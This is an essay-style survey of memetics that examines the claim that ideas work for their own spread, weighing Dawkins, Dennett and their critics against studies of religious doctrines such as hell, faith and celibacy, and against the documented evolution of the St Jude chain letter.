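# Memetics and the claim that ideas pursue their own propagation

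## What it means to say that an idea works for its own spread

Memetics was a research programme that tried to explain culture by the selection of memes. A meme is a unit of culture, such as a tune, a belief or a technique, regarded as something that people copy from one another. (Internet memes are a recent and narrow example.) The programme's central claim is that a belief or custom may be common because it is good at spreading, whether or not it is true, useful or pleasant for the people who adopt it. Scholars of culture have largely abandoned memetics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001, revised 2022), though some of its insights survive in other evolutionary theories. The central claim could still be true of some items and false of most. Before anyone can tell which items it is true of, the claim has to be stated without attributing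 wishes to ideas.

### Genes and a second replicator

The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) argued in *Memes*, the closing chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, that genes are special because they are replicators. He later defined a replicator as "anything of which copies are made", which includes any sheet of paper that is photocopied. The replicators that matter for evolution are those Dawkins called active, whose own nature affects how often they are copied. A gene that darkens a moth's wings is active if dark moths escape more birds and leave more young, and a printed joke is active if people copy it because it is funny.

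Dawkins argued that genes are just the replicator that happens to prevail on this planet, and that any other replicator would, given certain further conditions, tend to start an evolutionary process of its own. He thought one had already appeared in human culture, the meme, which is copied through imitation as genes are copied through DNA replication.

Dawkins disagreed with fellow Darwinians who explained customs by their biological advantages. They argued, for instance, that tribal religion strengthened the group identity of a species that hunted in packs. Dawkins found such explanations plausible but thought they could not account for the immense differences between human cultures. He wrote that they overlooked the possibility that a cultural trait may have evolved as it has "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

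The chapter's clearest example is the song of the saddleback, a bird that P. F. Jenkins studied on an island off New Zealand. The males there shared a pool of about nine songs. Young males learned songs from their neighbours rather than inheriting them from their fathers. Sometimes a bird got a song wrong, and the new version could then remain stable for years as younger birds learned it accurately.

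Dawkins named three qualities that make a replicator successful: longevity (how long copies last), fecundity (how many further copies they give rise to) and fidelity (how closely a copy matches its original). In human culture, the longevity of a single copy hardly matters, since "Auld Lang Syne" survives the death of any one person who knows it. Fecundity matters more, and he suggested rough measures such as citations for a scientific idea, sales figures for a style of shoe, and the number of people whistling a tune in the street. He admitted to being on "shaky ground" with fidelity, because people often change ideas when they pass them on. He had done so himself in *The Selfish Gene*, where he borrowed heavily from the biologist Robert Trivers but changed the emphasis and mixed in other people's ideas.

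Dawkins responded to this problem by making the unit flexible. Biologists who accept Darwin's theory all hold somewhat different versions of it, and he defined the meme as whatever those versions have in common, which excludes their differences by definition. This may be too convenient, because the level of detail in the description determines whether a great many beliefs match or none do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains a more general version of this complaint, that the claim that replication is fundamental becomes arbitrary without a principled way to choose the level of detail.

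Dawkins was less committed to memetics than many of his readers were. In notes to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, he wrote that he was not sure whether human culture meets the conditions for a Darwinian process. He had wanted "to cut the gene down to size" by showing that DNA need not be the only replicator.

### Selection does not need exact copies

Darwin had already applied selection to culture in 1871, when he approvingly cited the linguist Max Müller's remark that shorter and easier words are constantly gaining the upper hand (quoted by the philosopher Tim Lewens in *Cultural Selection*, 2024). Applying selection to words in this way doesn't require a theory of replicators. The geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1970 formulation of natural selection has three conditions: the members of a population vary, the variation leads some to reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble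 their parents in the traits that make the difference. When all three hold, a population can change because some variants leave more descendants than others.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, pointed out that the last condition is weak. Parents and offspring need only be more alike than two members of the population picked at random, and no structure has to be passed down intact.

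An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that selection can raise a population's mean size even when copying is poor. Two parents, of size 0.75 and size 1, reproduce without mates. The smaller has three offspring and the larger has four, so selection favours size. The smaller parent's offspring measure 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95, and the larger parent's measure 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, so only two of the seven match their parent. The two broods average 0.85 and 0.9. The parents differ by 0.25 and the brood averages by 0.05, so the heritability of size in this population is 0.05 divided by 0.25, or 0.2. Mean size still rises, from 0.875 to about 0.879. The whole rise comes from the larger parent's extra offspring, because the mean would have stayed at 0.875 if both parents had left equal numbers of offspring with those same averages.

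A defender of replicators can reasonably answer that this is selection mixed with something like mutation, and that replication is the pure case. But the defender then concedes the main point, that culture might evolve by selection and contain few replicators.

Replicators do matter, however, for the thesis that an idea works for its own spread, because "its own" must refer to something that stays recognisably the same from one head to the next. Godfrey-Smith's test is that Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in relevant respects and X was causally involved in producing Y in a way responsible for the similarity. X need not do the copying. A page on a photocopier passes the test because the copy looks as it does because of the page. Godfrey-Smith thought birdsong was a good candidate. He doubted that much of human culture would qualify, because where ideas constantly blend and a similarity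 between past and present has many scattered causes, the similarity cannot be traced through a single line of descent. Replicators in human culture might be rare, or confined to "unimportant phenomena involving photocopiers". A note adds that he meant unimportant for theory, not in practice.

### Purposes that nobody had

Biologists say that genes are "trying" to increase their numbers. As Dawkins explained, this is shorthand for saying that genes that behave in ways that increase their numbers tend to be the genes whose effects we see in the world. To say that an idea "pursues" its own spread is the same kind of shorthand. A tune has no desire to be sung, but among many variants of a tune, those with features that lead people to sing them are the ones still around a century later. An observer who meets only the survivors may think those features look chosen to get the tune sung.

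One example is the refrain of "Auld Lang Syne", which Burns wrote as "For auld lang syne" but nearly everyone sings as "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins's explanation is that the *s* and *k* of "sake" are easy to hear over a roomful of voices, so a child who doesn't know the words hears the wrong version even when only a few people are singing it, and copies it. Nobody has to prefer the altered line or gain anything by it. Dawkins had no data for this, but he proposed an experiment in which a few people start singing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether others pick up the added *s*.

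In Dawkins's companion example, many people sing "Britannia rules the waves" where the poet wrote "Britannia, rule the waves". The extra *s* is again easier to hear, but he added that the line is also easier to understand as a plain statement of fact. If that is the reason, each singer may be independently changing the line to the sense that comes naturally, and competition between copies would not be needed to explain the result.

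In *Comment on Boudry*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2018) calls a purpose a "free-floating rationale" if it explains a design even though no mind ever thought of it. For example, the lancet fluke, a parasite that breeds in sheep, drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a sheep may swallow them both.

### Who benefits

In *The Evolution of Culture*, Dennett asks the lawyer's question *cui bono*, "who benefits?", about cultural traits. The beneficiary may be the carrier, as when a fisherman uses a better hook, or the person who promotes the trait, possibly at the carrier's expense. It may be the group, as in the theory of tribal religion that Dawkins found inadequate. Or it may be the trait itself, but only in the sense that more copies of it come to exist. Scholars can disagree about who benefits from a single practice. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) recount in *'Viral' Hunts?* how historians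 variously named the clergy, the rich and the community as the beneficiaries of the European witch trials.

Dennett uses Coca-Cola to illustrate the ordinary explanations of why something spreads. On his account, Coke bottles become more numerous because a growing number of customers choose the drink. If advertising has fooled them, the desires that explain the spread are those of the advertisers and whoever hired them. Buyers and sellers are enough to explain it, and saying that the bottle also "benefits" from its multiplication adds nothing.

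Dennett leaves a great deal of culture to explanations of this kind. The meme's-eye view, which explains a trait by how it helps the trait itself to spread, is most useful where an item spreads through carriers who are unaware of it, indifferent to it or even opposed to it. Such an item need not be harmful, since Dennett expects memes to include neutral and helpful ones as well as parasites. In *The Case for Memetics*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, who is sympathetic to the approach, puts the overlap between what is good for people and what is good for their memes at perhaps 95 per cent. That figure is a guess, but it shows how little even a supporter of memetics claims that it alone can explain.

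Stewart-Williams also worries that the claim may be true almost by definition, since whatever survives must, luck aside, have had features that helped it survive. The word "benefit" causes the problem, because a slogan can't be better or worse off as a person can. It can benefit only by being copied, so every widespread item benefits from whatever made it widespread. Godfrey-Smith regards most talk of "ultimate" beneficiaries in evolution as metaphor for a similar reason, because there are facts about which things a process helped to survive and multiply but no further fact about whom the process was for. The answer "the item itself" is therefore informative only when the other three answers have failed.

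It is harder than it sounds to show that an idea works for its own spread. Einstein's E=mc² is all over T-shirts and Newton's F=ma is not, though most people who pass Einstein's equation on only vaguely understand it. Dennett thinks this calls for the meme's-eye view. But people's own interests could explain it, as they do with Coca-Cola, because wearers like to look clever and shops like to sell shirts.

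The underlying difficulty is explaining how a cultural item can develop a purpose that conflicts with the purposes of the people who hold it. Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, name this difficulty after the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Dennett replies that flukes and viruses evolve such effects mindlessly, and that a meme could do the same. His reply shows only that this is possible. Flukes have genes that pass down nearly intact over many generations, long enough for small improvements to accumulate, and whether a given cultural item has anything comparable is an empirical question about that item.

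### The rival account and four questions

The main rival to memetics, the theory of cultural attraction, holds that people reconstruct ideas instead of copying them. A listener receives incomplete information and infers the rest. The anthropologist Robert Aunger gives the example of understanding an ironic compliment in *What's the matter with memes?* On this view, an idea changes almost every time someone passes it on, and the changes tend towards certain forms, called attractors, that human minds favour. A tradition can therefore remain stable even if nobody copies it accurately, so stability alone is not evidence for memes.

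Four questions help to tell the accounts apart in a given case.

To measure how faithfully people copy an idea, researchers have to decide what counts as a unit and how much detail must match before they count any matches. Otherwise they will find fidelity everywhere. Aunger's conditions for replication are a useful check: the source helps cause the copy, the two are alike, the likeness comes from the source, and both exist together for a while. A yawn that sets off another yawn fails the third condition, because the second person could already yawn.

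An idea works for its own spread if its content causes people to copy it. Blank tax forms exist in their millions because a tax office prints them, not because their wording moves anyone to reproduce them, and without the office the copying would stop. A good joke spreads without any such office because people who hear it want to repeat it.

Selection, transformation or human design may explain an item's form. Selection requires rival variants, some of which spread faster than others. Transformation occurs when people alter an item as they pass it on, and a sign of it is that separate chains of people change the item in the same direction. Design requires a designer, whom historians can sometimes identify. More than one of these may shape the same item. Dennett (1998), in *Memes: Myths, Misunderstandings and Misgivings*, gives the example of the dachshund. Breeders wanted short legs, and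 selection produced them, with the breeders' choices as the selective pressure. Lewens finds a mixture in Darwin's history of morality, in which selection shapes the early social instincts, but morality then develops without it as people reason and tell one another what they have learned about doing good.

The search for who benefits from an idea's spread starts with carriers, promoters and groups, and ends with the idea itself. Finding no person or group that benefits is weaker evidence than it looks that the idea works for its own spread. People keep up practices that they wrongly believe will help them, and that belief is still a human reason for passing the practices on.

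## Religious doctrines: threats of hell, praise of faith, celibate priests

Religion was Dawkins's most prominent test of the idea of memes. He began with belief in a god, which he thought lasts because it appeals to people. It answers hard questions about existence, offers hope that the next world will put right the injustices of this one, and comforts people much as a doctor's placebo does. If that is the whole explanation, the belief spreads because it benefits believers, much as Coca-Cola sells because people like it. Hell, blind faith and priestly celibacy are better tests because each seems to leave the believer worse off.

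### The threat of hell

Many children and some adults believe that they will suffer torments after death if they disobey their priests' rules. Dawkins called this threat a nasty but highly effective technique of persuasion. He doubted that priests were clever enough to have planned it, and thought it more likely that the idea of hell fire is "self perpetuating, because of its own deep psychological impact".

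A frightening idea may be easy to remember, and a believer who fears hell may be slow to leave the church, but neither makes anyone teach the idea to somebody else. In *Darwin and Humanity*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore, a leading defender of memetics, offers one reason to teach it. Believers are promised heaven only if they obey the religion's rules, which include passing the religion on. Even without such a rule, parents who believe in hell have a strong reason to warn their children about it.

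Those parents act out of love, an ordinary human motive. But unlike the taste for sweet drinks, which existed before anybody sold Coca-Cola, the fear of hell doesn't exist until someone has been told about hell. The doctrine produces the fear that leads people to teach it, so there is a good case that its content causes its copying. The case that selection explains its design is much weaker. Dawkins offered no history of harsher versions of hell displacing milder ones, and without one, his doubt that priests were clever enough to design the doctrine is only a hunch.

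*The Emotional Toll of Hell*, which draws on comparisons between countries and on experiments, reports that belief in hell reliably lowers well-being. It suggests that the belief persists because fear of punishment makes people follow rules, which benefits the group even though the belief distresses the individual. Some support comes from research summarised in *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius*, in which people who thought a god would punish a behaviour were less likely to engage in it. Belief in punishing, moralising gods also tends to be more common in larger and more stratified societies, though *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that these comparisons rely on ethnographic databases with missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding.

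### Praise of faith, and doctrines that travel together

The apostle Thomas demanded evidence. Dawkins thought that Christians tell his story so that listeners will admire the other apostles, who needed none. A belief that scrutiny would destroy will last longer in someone who thinks scrutiny is wrong. Praise of faith therefore helps a religion keep believers rather than win them, although believers who stay have more years in which to win others. Because it doesn't specify what to have faith in, it needs a doctrine to accompany it, and it can protect any doctrine, true or false.

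Dawkins treated religious ideas as a set. Genes for a carnivore's teeth do best in a population that also has genes for suitable claws and guts, and he conjectured that a doctrine likewise does best alongside doctrines that help it spread. Later writers call such a set a memeplex. Fear of hell gives believers a reason not to doubt, praise of faith discourages them from asking for evidence of hell, and priests teach both. Once most people hold the whole set, an idea that fits badly with it will have trouble spreading.

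However, doctrines can also spread together simply because a church writes them into one creed and trains its teachers in it, whether or not the doctrines help one another spread. To show that two doctrines do help each other, researchers would have to find places where people hold one without the other and check whether it spreads less well there.

### "Viruses of the Mind"

Dawkins went further in *Viruses of the Mind* (1991), an essay he delivered as a lecture in London in 1992 and published in 1993. A virus needs an environment that copies information accurately and obeys the instructions it contains. Cells and computers provide this, and Dawkins argued that human brains do too, though less perfectly. As evidence of accurate copying, he cited regional accents, which are stable enough for a New Yorker to tell the Bronx from Brooklyn. As evidence of obedience, he noted that the great majority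 of children follow their parents' religion, including its instructions to kneel, bow or nod.

Dawkins then listed the symptoms of infection in the style of a medical textbook. The patient has a strong conviction that isn't based on evidence, and he may consider it more virtuous for that reason. He enjoys mysteries and doesn't want anyone to solve them. He is intolerant of rival believers and sometimes even kills them. He usually shares his parents' faith, and if he doesn't, he has probably met an unusually persuasive preacher. Dawkins compared inheriting a faith from parents to Huntington's disease and being converted by a preacher to measles.

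He might have taken that comparison further. A parasite that passes only from parent to child, unlike one that spreads between strangers, cannot do much harm before its hosts have had children, because it would die out with them. If nearly everyone gets their religion from their parents, as Dawkins insisted, then most religious doctrines should be fairly harmless to family life, and some may well help it. Inheritance from parents is also poor evidence of infection, since children get their first language the same way, and Dawkins himself described a child's readiness to absorb language as useful.

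Dawkins did not consider science a mind virus. He argued that people test scientific ideas before accepting them, much as they evaluate a good computer program before recommending it, whereas a computer virus spreads only because its code contains the instruction to spread it. In *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, the philosopher Ray Percival objected that Dawkins played down the role of truth and logic in the survival of theories. Percival judged the supposed symptoms of a mind virus to be either weak protection against criticism or virtues, and he thought that Dawkins's own view of rationality could just as well count as a mind virus. The experience of the philosopher Anthony Kenny, whom Dawkins cited, supports the point about weak protection. Kenny wrote that as a young Catholic priest he gazed at the consecrated bread like a lover, yet he eventually left the priesthood because he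 could not tolerate the contradictions he found in Catholic belief.

The essay also contains a rival explanation. Helena Cronin had suggested to Dawkins that difficult beliefs might work like a peacock's tail, which impresses peahens because only a fit male can carry it. Believers might gain prestige by believing things that others find too hard to believe. Dawkins quoted a rabbi who thought that keeping a dietary law with no stated reason was better proof of faith than not committing murder, which is easy. Dawkins treated all this as part of the infection, but if professing a hard belief earns respect, self-interest may be enough to explain why believers do it.

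### Celibacy

Celibacy is the hardest of the three examples to explain by biological advantage, because a gene that made people celibate would normally die out. Dawkins argued that a rule of celibacy could still spread, because priests pass it on to boys who have not yet decided what to do with their lives. If a priest's influence depends on how much time he gives to his flock, and marriage would take up much of that time, a celibate priest will inspire more boys to follow him than a married priest will. The rule will then spread even though the men who keep it have no children. Blackmore wrote in the New Statesman (2007) that such priests devote their time to passing on memes instead of genes.

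Dawkins offered this explanation only "for the sake of argument", and he had no figures on how many recruits married and celibate priests attract. The Roman Catholic Church requires celibacy of nearly all the priests it ordains, so bishops keep the rule going by enforcing it. Dawkins's mechanism might still explain why a church with the rule outgrows a church without it, but the competition would then be between churches.

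Celibacy might also help a religion by making its priests more convincing, since people may take a preacher more seriously if he has given up something they would hate to lose. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies costly displays such as firewalking and animal sacrifice, builds on a long line of research linking them to deep commitment to shared beliefs and cooperation within the group. A priest with a secret wife would separate this explanation from the one about time, because he would still be credible even though his marriage took time away from his work.

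The priest's family may also benefit from his celibacy. Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, surveyed 530 households of Tibetan farmers and herders in Gansu, in western China, where some parents used to send a son, rarely the eldest, to a Buddhist monastery. Men with a monk for a brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and about as many as men with no brothers. Men with a monk for a son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men with only lay sons. The researchers concluded that a monk helps his brothers by not competing with them for the family's resources. In their mathematical model, natural selection can favour sending a minority of sons to the monastery if this helps their brothers, but only if the parents make the decision, because they gain descendants while the monk gives up having children.

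Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, pointed out that sending a son to the monastery may not give parents more grandchildren. If parents with two sons send one, the other has 1.75 times the usual number of children, but two lay sons would have had twice the usual number between them. Parents with three sons would gain grandchildren by sending one, since the two who stay at home would have 3.5 times the usual number instead of 3. But the government limited these families to three children, and three-child families with two sons and a daughter should be about three times as common as those with three sons.

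The number of grandchildren is the better measure because it already accounts for the monk having no children. Von Pein and colleagues suspected that this comparison was faulty too. It seemed to include men with only one son, who would rarely send him away and who probably had more daughters than the other men. The survey recorded fewer children for women than for men, so extra daughters would have lowered these men's count of grandchildren. They could not check this because the public data omitted the number of sons.

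In *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) tested the family explanation on 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. (Mace also worked on the Tibetan study.) If celibacy relieves competition between siblings, it should be most common where siblings have most to compete for. They found it more often in monogamous societies and, less certainly, where families pass down land. Monks were relatively more common where the groom's family pays for the marriage, and nuns where the bride's family pays, though the evidence for nuns was weaker. Many estimates were imprecise, and the researchers had to count a society as having no celibacy whenever they found no mention of it in the ethnographic record.

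Religion still mattered in the results. Buddhist and Christian societies were especially likely to have celibacy, and differences between religions accounted for more of the variation in whether a society had celibates at all than shared ancestry did. Hindu societies had no female celibacy, even though heavy dowries gave some families a reason to want it. Family interests may explain why parents are willing to give up a child, but they don't explain why only some religions give parents a way to do so.

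### Parasites, commensals and mutualists

One doctrine can therefore harm a son and help his father. Dennett's scheme for sorting memes allows for this because it doesn't start by treating religion as a disease. He borrowed three categories from biology: parasites, which lower their host's fitness; commensals, which don't affect it; and mutualists, which raise it. He placed memes on a continuum from harmful to helpful, and no practical test could find the exact point where benefit turns into harm.

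Dennett wrote that the ultimate beneficiary is "the meme itself, not its carriers". He proposed this as a neutral point of view from which to compare many explanations, including the traditional ones, and said it was "not to be heard as a bold empirical claim".

Particular doctrines are harder to classify than the scheme suggests. Fitness here means success in leaving offspring, so a rule of celibacy is a parasite on the monk but perhaps a mutualist for his father. The monk may also have a contented life, which this measure leaves out.

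Dennett also thought there are limits to how harmful a meme can be. In what he called a "Just-so Story", he imagined a drumming habit that spreads among early humans simply because they imitate one another. If the noise frightened away their food, less harmful versions of the habit would tend to replace it, because there would be more healthy people to take them up. The Peoples Temple is an extreme case. Its leader, Jim Jones, persuaded more than 900 followers to drink cyanide in Guyana, and, as Dawkins noted, the sect became extinct. A doctrine that ruins the people who hold it can last only if they pass it on first, or if others do so for them.

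Jones also illustrates how clergy can benefit, since he proclaimed himself the only person in the sect permitted to have sex. Dawkins wrote scathingly about television evangelists who ask viewers for money and spend it on asking for more. The preachers' own interests are enough to explain their preaching in such cases, but self-interest does much less to explain why a mother warns her child about hell when she gains nothing by it.

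### Costly rules in American communes

The last possible beneficiary is the group. Many religions demand sacrifices that have no obvious use, such as fasts and food taboos. According to the costly signalling theory of religion, these demands promote cooperation because only committed people will put up with them. This keeps out people who want the benefits of membership without the work, and lets members trust one another.

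*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested the theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Communes are good subjects because they depend on shared labour and cannot survive if too many members shirk. The study compared the constraints and rituals that each commune imposed with how long it lasted. Religious communes that demanded more of their members survived longer, but such demands made no similar difference among the secular communes.

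The secular result is awkward for the simplest form of the theory, since giving something up should demonstrate commitment to a political ideal as well as to a god. The religious result suggests that a seemingly pointless rule can help the group that keeps it. But the study can't distinguish a benefit to the group from a benefit to the doctrine, because a commune that survives also keeps its doctrine alive. A commune's lifespan also doesn't show how many people adopted its beliefs. And members' devotion may lead to strict demands rather than result from them, since a commune can ask more of devoted members.

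A larger study of modern communes casts some doubt on whether religion itself helps them survive. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 American communes from 1995 to 2000. About 86 per cent of the religious ones survived, against 78 per cent of the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other factors. Larger and older communes were more likely to survive, as were those that owned their land. Joining fees and compulsory income sharing, which are a kind of costly requirement, had no significant effect.

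This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that religion helped communes survive. Missing data reduced the final analysis to 233 communes. The estimated odds of survival were about one and a half times as high for religious communes, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The religious communes were also older on average, and if religion had helped them reach that age, controlling for age would hide part of its effect. Bader and colleagues acknowledged that religion might work indirectly in this way, and they had no data on how strict each commune's theology was.

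### Whether a meme's-eye story fits everything

Critics often object that defenders of memetics can explain any doctrine after the fact. Dawkins explained belief in a god by the comfort it gives and belief in hell by the anguish it causes. Someone could just as easily say that a relaxed religion spreads because it is easy to join and a strict one because it is hard to leave. Aunger challenged defenders of memes to either prove that memes exist or produce predictions that are unique to the theory and supported by evidence. In *The meme's eye view*, Blackmore replied that the theory needs no proof that memes exist, because of how Dawkins defined "meme", and that the better question is whether the theory has any scientific value. Her reply makes Aunger's demand for predictions even more important.

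Defenders of the meme's-eye view can point to its prediction that some doctrines will spread even though they harm the people who hold them. This conflicts with the view that people adopt only what is good for them. But explanations that appeal to clergy, families or groups also allow believers to suffer, so long as somebody else gains. The prediction therefore favours the meme's-eye view only where those explanations have failed.

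Researchers could follow congregations that preach hell to different degrees and record how many converts they win, how many of their children stay, and how well their members keep the rules. *The Emotional Toll of Hell* proposes part of this, a comparison of conversion rates between harsher and gentler sects, and suggests that religions may become gentler where secular institutions already keep order. If fear alone sustains the doctrine, congregations that preach hell should retain more of their children even where the preaching doesn't improve behavior. For praise of faith, researchers could measure how long people keep a doctrine after hearing strong objections to it, in communities that do and don't condemn doubt.

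Celibacy would be the easiest to test. In a church that ordains both married and celibate men, researchers could count how many boys follow each kind of priest into the priesthood. If Dawkins is right, more should follow the celibate priests. If celibacy instead benefits families, the number of monks should depend more on land and jobs. Šaffa and colleagues report that monasticism in Thailand declined in the 1960s, after the state made schooling compulsory and a growing economy left sons less dependent on their parents' property. That fits the family explanation, although schools may also have drawn boys away from the monasteries for reasons unrelated to inheritance.

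## Chain letters: texts that ask to be copied

If Blackmore is right, religions last partly because they tell believers to pass them on. In a chain letter, that instruction takes up most of the page. Chain letters are also easier to study than doctrines, because collectors have kept dated copies that anyone can compare word by word. *Chain Letter Evolution* (1998, revised 2016), by the mathematician Daniel VanArsdale, draws on an archive of more than 900 letters.

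### The St Jude letter

In March 1994 the legal scholar Oliver Goodenough received a chain letter in Vermont signed "St. Jude". Goodenough and Dawkins (1994) published it in Nature that September in *The 'St Jude' mind virus*. The letter, preserved in The Paper Chain Letter Archive as *With Love All Things are Possible* (1994), tells the reader to make 20 copies and send them to "friends and associates" within 96 hours, and promises good luck within four days.

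Much of the rest consists of stories about earlier recipients. One man had his secretary make the copies and won 20 million in a lottery. An office worker forgot about the letter and lost his job, then found the letter again, mailed his 20 copies and got a better job. Dolan Fairchild didn't believe the letter, threw it away and died nine days later.

The chain continues only if a recipient keeps the letter, decides to obey it, makes legible copies and sends them to people who may do the same. VanArsdale shows that most of the text helps with one of these steps. Fairchild's death and the assurance that "This is no joke" discourage people from throwing the letter away. So does the instruction to send no money, which first appeared around 1939, a few years after letters asking for money had flooded the American mail. Readers could see at a glance that this letter did not ask for money.

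The stories suit readers in different circumstances. The lottery winner's story may tempt someone with a lottery ticket. Someone who has just had good luck may be worried by the story of George Welch, who received $7,775,000 but failed to circulate the letter and lost his wife. The office worker's story suggests to people who have missed the deadline and then had bad luck that they can still put things right.

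One story is about a young woman in California whose letter was so faded that she could hardly read it. She promised herself that she would retype it but put it off, and had expensive car trouble. When she finally typed it, she got a new car. The story gives recipients a reason to retype a faded letter. A chain that relies on photocopiers needs someone to do this now and then, because in VanArsdale's tests a page lost much of its legibility after about 15 generations of photocopying.

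The advice to choose people who "need good luck" helps with the last step, since people in trouble may be more willing to try anything.

Some of the stories have probably come true by coincidence. VanArsdale estimated that over 25 years about 36,000 people in English-speaking countries died exactly nine days after throwing such a letter away in disbelief. He assumed that 250 million adults had each thrown away six letters and that they died at the ordinary American rate.

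But not every part of the letter has a use. The original is supposedly in New England, yet the chain also "comes from" Venezuela, because somebody in the early 1970s put two different chain letters on one page, perhaps just to save on photocopying. In the archive, St Jude's name first appears on this family of letters in 1987, and VanArsdale guesses that it made little difference to their success.

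### Viral sentences

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devoted a column in Scientific American to viral sentences, which prompt people to copy them, and his readers sent in examples. Blackmore describes them in *The Power of the Meme Meme*. The simplest was "Copy me!" Others added a reason to comply, either a curse on anyone who didn't say the sentence or three wishes for anyone who did. Chain letters were the most elaborate examples. One reader proposed the name "memetics" for the study of memes.

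Dawkins thought a virus needs two things from its surroundings, accurate copying and obedience to instructions. The sentences "Copy me!" and "Copy me or I'll curse you" help to separate these requirements. A photocopier copies any page accurately, but obedience depends on the text and the reader. The sentences are equally easy to copy, so if the second spreads further, the threat must be the reason.

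### How many readers have to obey

A chain letter can spread even if nearly everyone ignores it. Suppose a share q of recipients obey, and each of them sends N copies. Each letter then leads on average to N × q letters in the next round, so after g rounds the original number has been multiplied by (N × q) to the power g. The chain grows if N × q is more than 1, holds steady if it equals 1, and dies out if it is less.

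For the St Jude letter N is 20, so the threshold for q is 1/20, or 5 per cent. If 200 people receive the letter and ten of them obey, those ten send out 200 more. The other 190 can throw theirs away without shrinking the chain. A letter that asks for only five copies needs 20 per cent of its readers to obey.

Small advantages near the threshold have large effects. If a new version persuades six readers in a hundred instead of five, each letter leads to an average of 1.2 new ones. Some recipients added the date to a growing list on their copies, and these lists suggest that each round of copying took about a week. At that rate the number of letters doubles in less than four weeks. VanArsdale calculated that 20 letters could become 26 million in 18 months. An older version would lose readers willing to copy it, because people who have just sent out 20 copies of one letter are unlikely to do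 it again for another. If the share of its readers who made copies fell from 5 to 4.5 per cent, its numbers would halve about every seven weeks.

In practice, N and q depend on each other, because copies take time and postage, and more people will refuse to make 20 than to make five. VanArsdale suspects that a rise in American postage in 1932 helped to reduce the usual request from nine copies to five. Some readers send only a few copies, so N should be the average number that obedient readers actually send. The share who obey also falls once most people have seen the letter. Nobody has measured that share, and the figure of five per cent is calculated for a steady chain in which obedient readers send all 20 copies.

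### A family tree of 33 letters

Natural selection also requires letters to inherit their wording from earlier letters. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, tested this on 33 versions of the St Jude letter collected between 1980 and 1995. Nearly all were faded photocopies of typed pages. Between them, they had 15 titles and 23 names for the office worker. The researchers supposed that people photocopied a letter until it was hard to read, and then someone retyped it and introduced new mistakes.

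A standard method for comparing genes lines up matching passages in order. It failed here because two of the letters had their sentences in a different order. Even with those two left out, it made three short letters look closely related because a short text has fewer places to differ.

Bennett and colleagues used file compression instead. A compression program shrinks a file by finding repetition in it. If two letters share a lot of text, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. To score how related two letters were, they added the two separate compressed sizes, subtracted the joint size, and divided the result by the joint size. Two letters that shrink to 1,000 bytes each, and to 1,250 bytes when compressed together, score (2,000 − 1,250) / 1,250, or 0.6. Identical letters score 1 and letters with nothing in common score 0. Another program built a family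 tree from the scores for every pair.

The tree was almost perfect, meaning that letters with the same distinctive feature nearly always sat on the same branch. One exception combined features from two branches, apparently because somebody had two letters at hand while typing a third. Similarly, bacteria can pick up genes from other bacteria as well as from their parents.

Unfamiliar names in the text changed most, while the parts the chain needed to continue did not change at all. Selection could explain this, since a letter that has lost its request for copies will have few descendants. But typists are also more likely to notice a mistake in a plain instruction than in the name "Carlo Dadditt", so the same pattern could arise without selection.

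Typists paid attention to the meaning. In the older letters, General Welch "lost his life", and the text then mentions "his death". In later ones, Gene Welch "lost his wife", and the text mentions "her death". Bennett and colleagues compared this to a pair of genetic mutations that are harmful separately but harmless together. A simpler explanation is that someone misread "life" as "wife" and then corrected the pronoun so that the sentence made sense.

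VanArsdale admired the tree but disputed one branch, in which a title about kissing someone you love descends from the title "With love all things are possible". His larger collection includes untitled letters from 1983 that are otherwise nearly identical to the letters with these titles, so people probably added the two titles independently.

### Versions that replaced their rivals

A family tree shows which letters descend from which, but VanArsdale's dates are better evidence of which changes helped them spread. In 1979 a postscript appeared that told readers not to send money or ignore the letter, and added that it works. It appears in three of his seven St Jude-type letters from 1978 and 1979, all eight from the next two years, and all 152 from 1982 to 2005, including several that had evidently lost part of it. The descendants of what was probably a single letter had replaced all the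 others. Dawkins had no comparable record of one version of the idea of hell replacing another.

The reason for this letter's success is less certain. Its descendants also promised good luck only "provided" the reader sent the letter on, whereas earlier versions had promised it to anyone who received one. VanArsdale could not tell whether this clause or the postscript mattered more. When a change helps a letter spread, the rest of the text is copied with it, which may be how St Jude's name spread.

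The story about the car had a similar success. The archive has 15 letters with the "With love" title from 1984 to 1986, none of which include the story. Of the 25 from 1990 to 1992, 24 include it. The story may have worked by getting people to retype faded copies, or because cars often break down, which would remind readers who had put the letter aside of its warning. To test the first explanation, VanArsdale checked whether letters with the story had sharper print, but he had too few to settle the matter.

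Some changes may have begun as accidents. A Latin American ancestor of the letter asked for 24 copies, and VanArsdale thinks someone probably confused the number of copies with a 24-hour deadline. If so, the mistake made the letter far more demanding when photocopiers were making large numbers of copies practical.

Some details lasted for reasons other than selection. In 1973 the unbeliever who dies in the letter was named Zarin Berrachille. Typists changed him to Zerin Berreskilli, Dalin Nairchild and, by 1983, Dalan Fairchild. After that the first name kept changing but the surname mostly stayed, because a typist can recognise "Fairchild" even on a blurred page. The name probably brought the letter few extra readers. It lasted because people kept correcting the text back to it, which is how the theory of cultural attraction explains stability.

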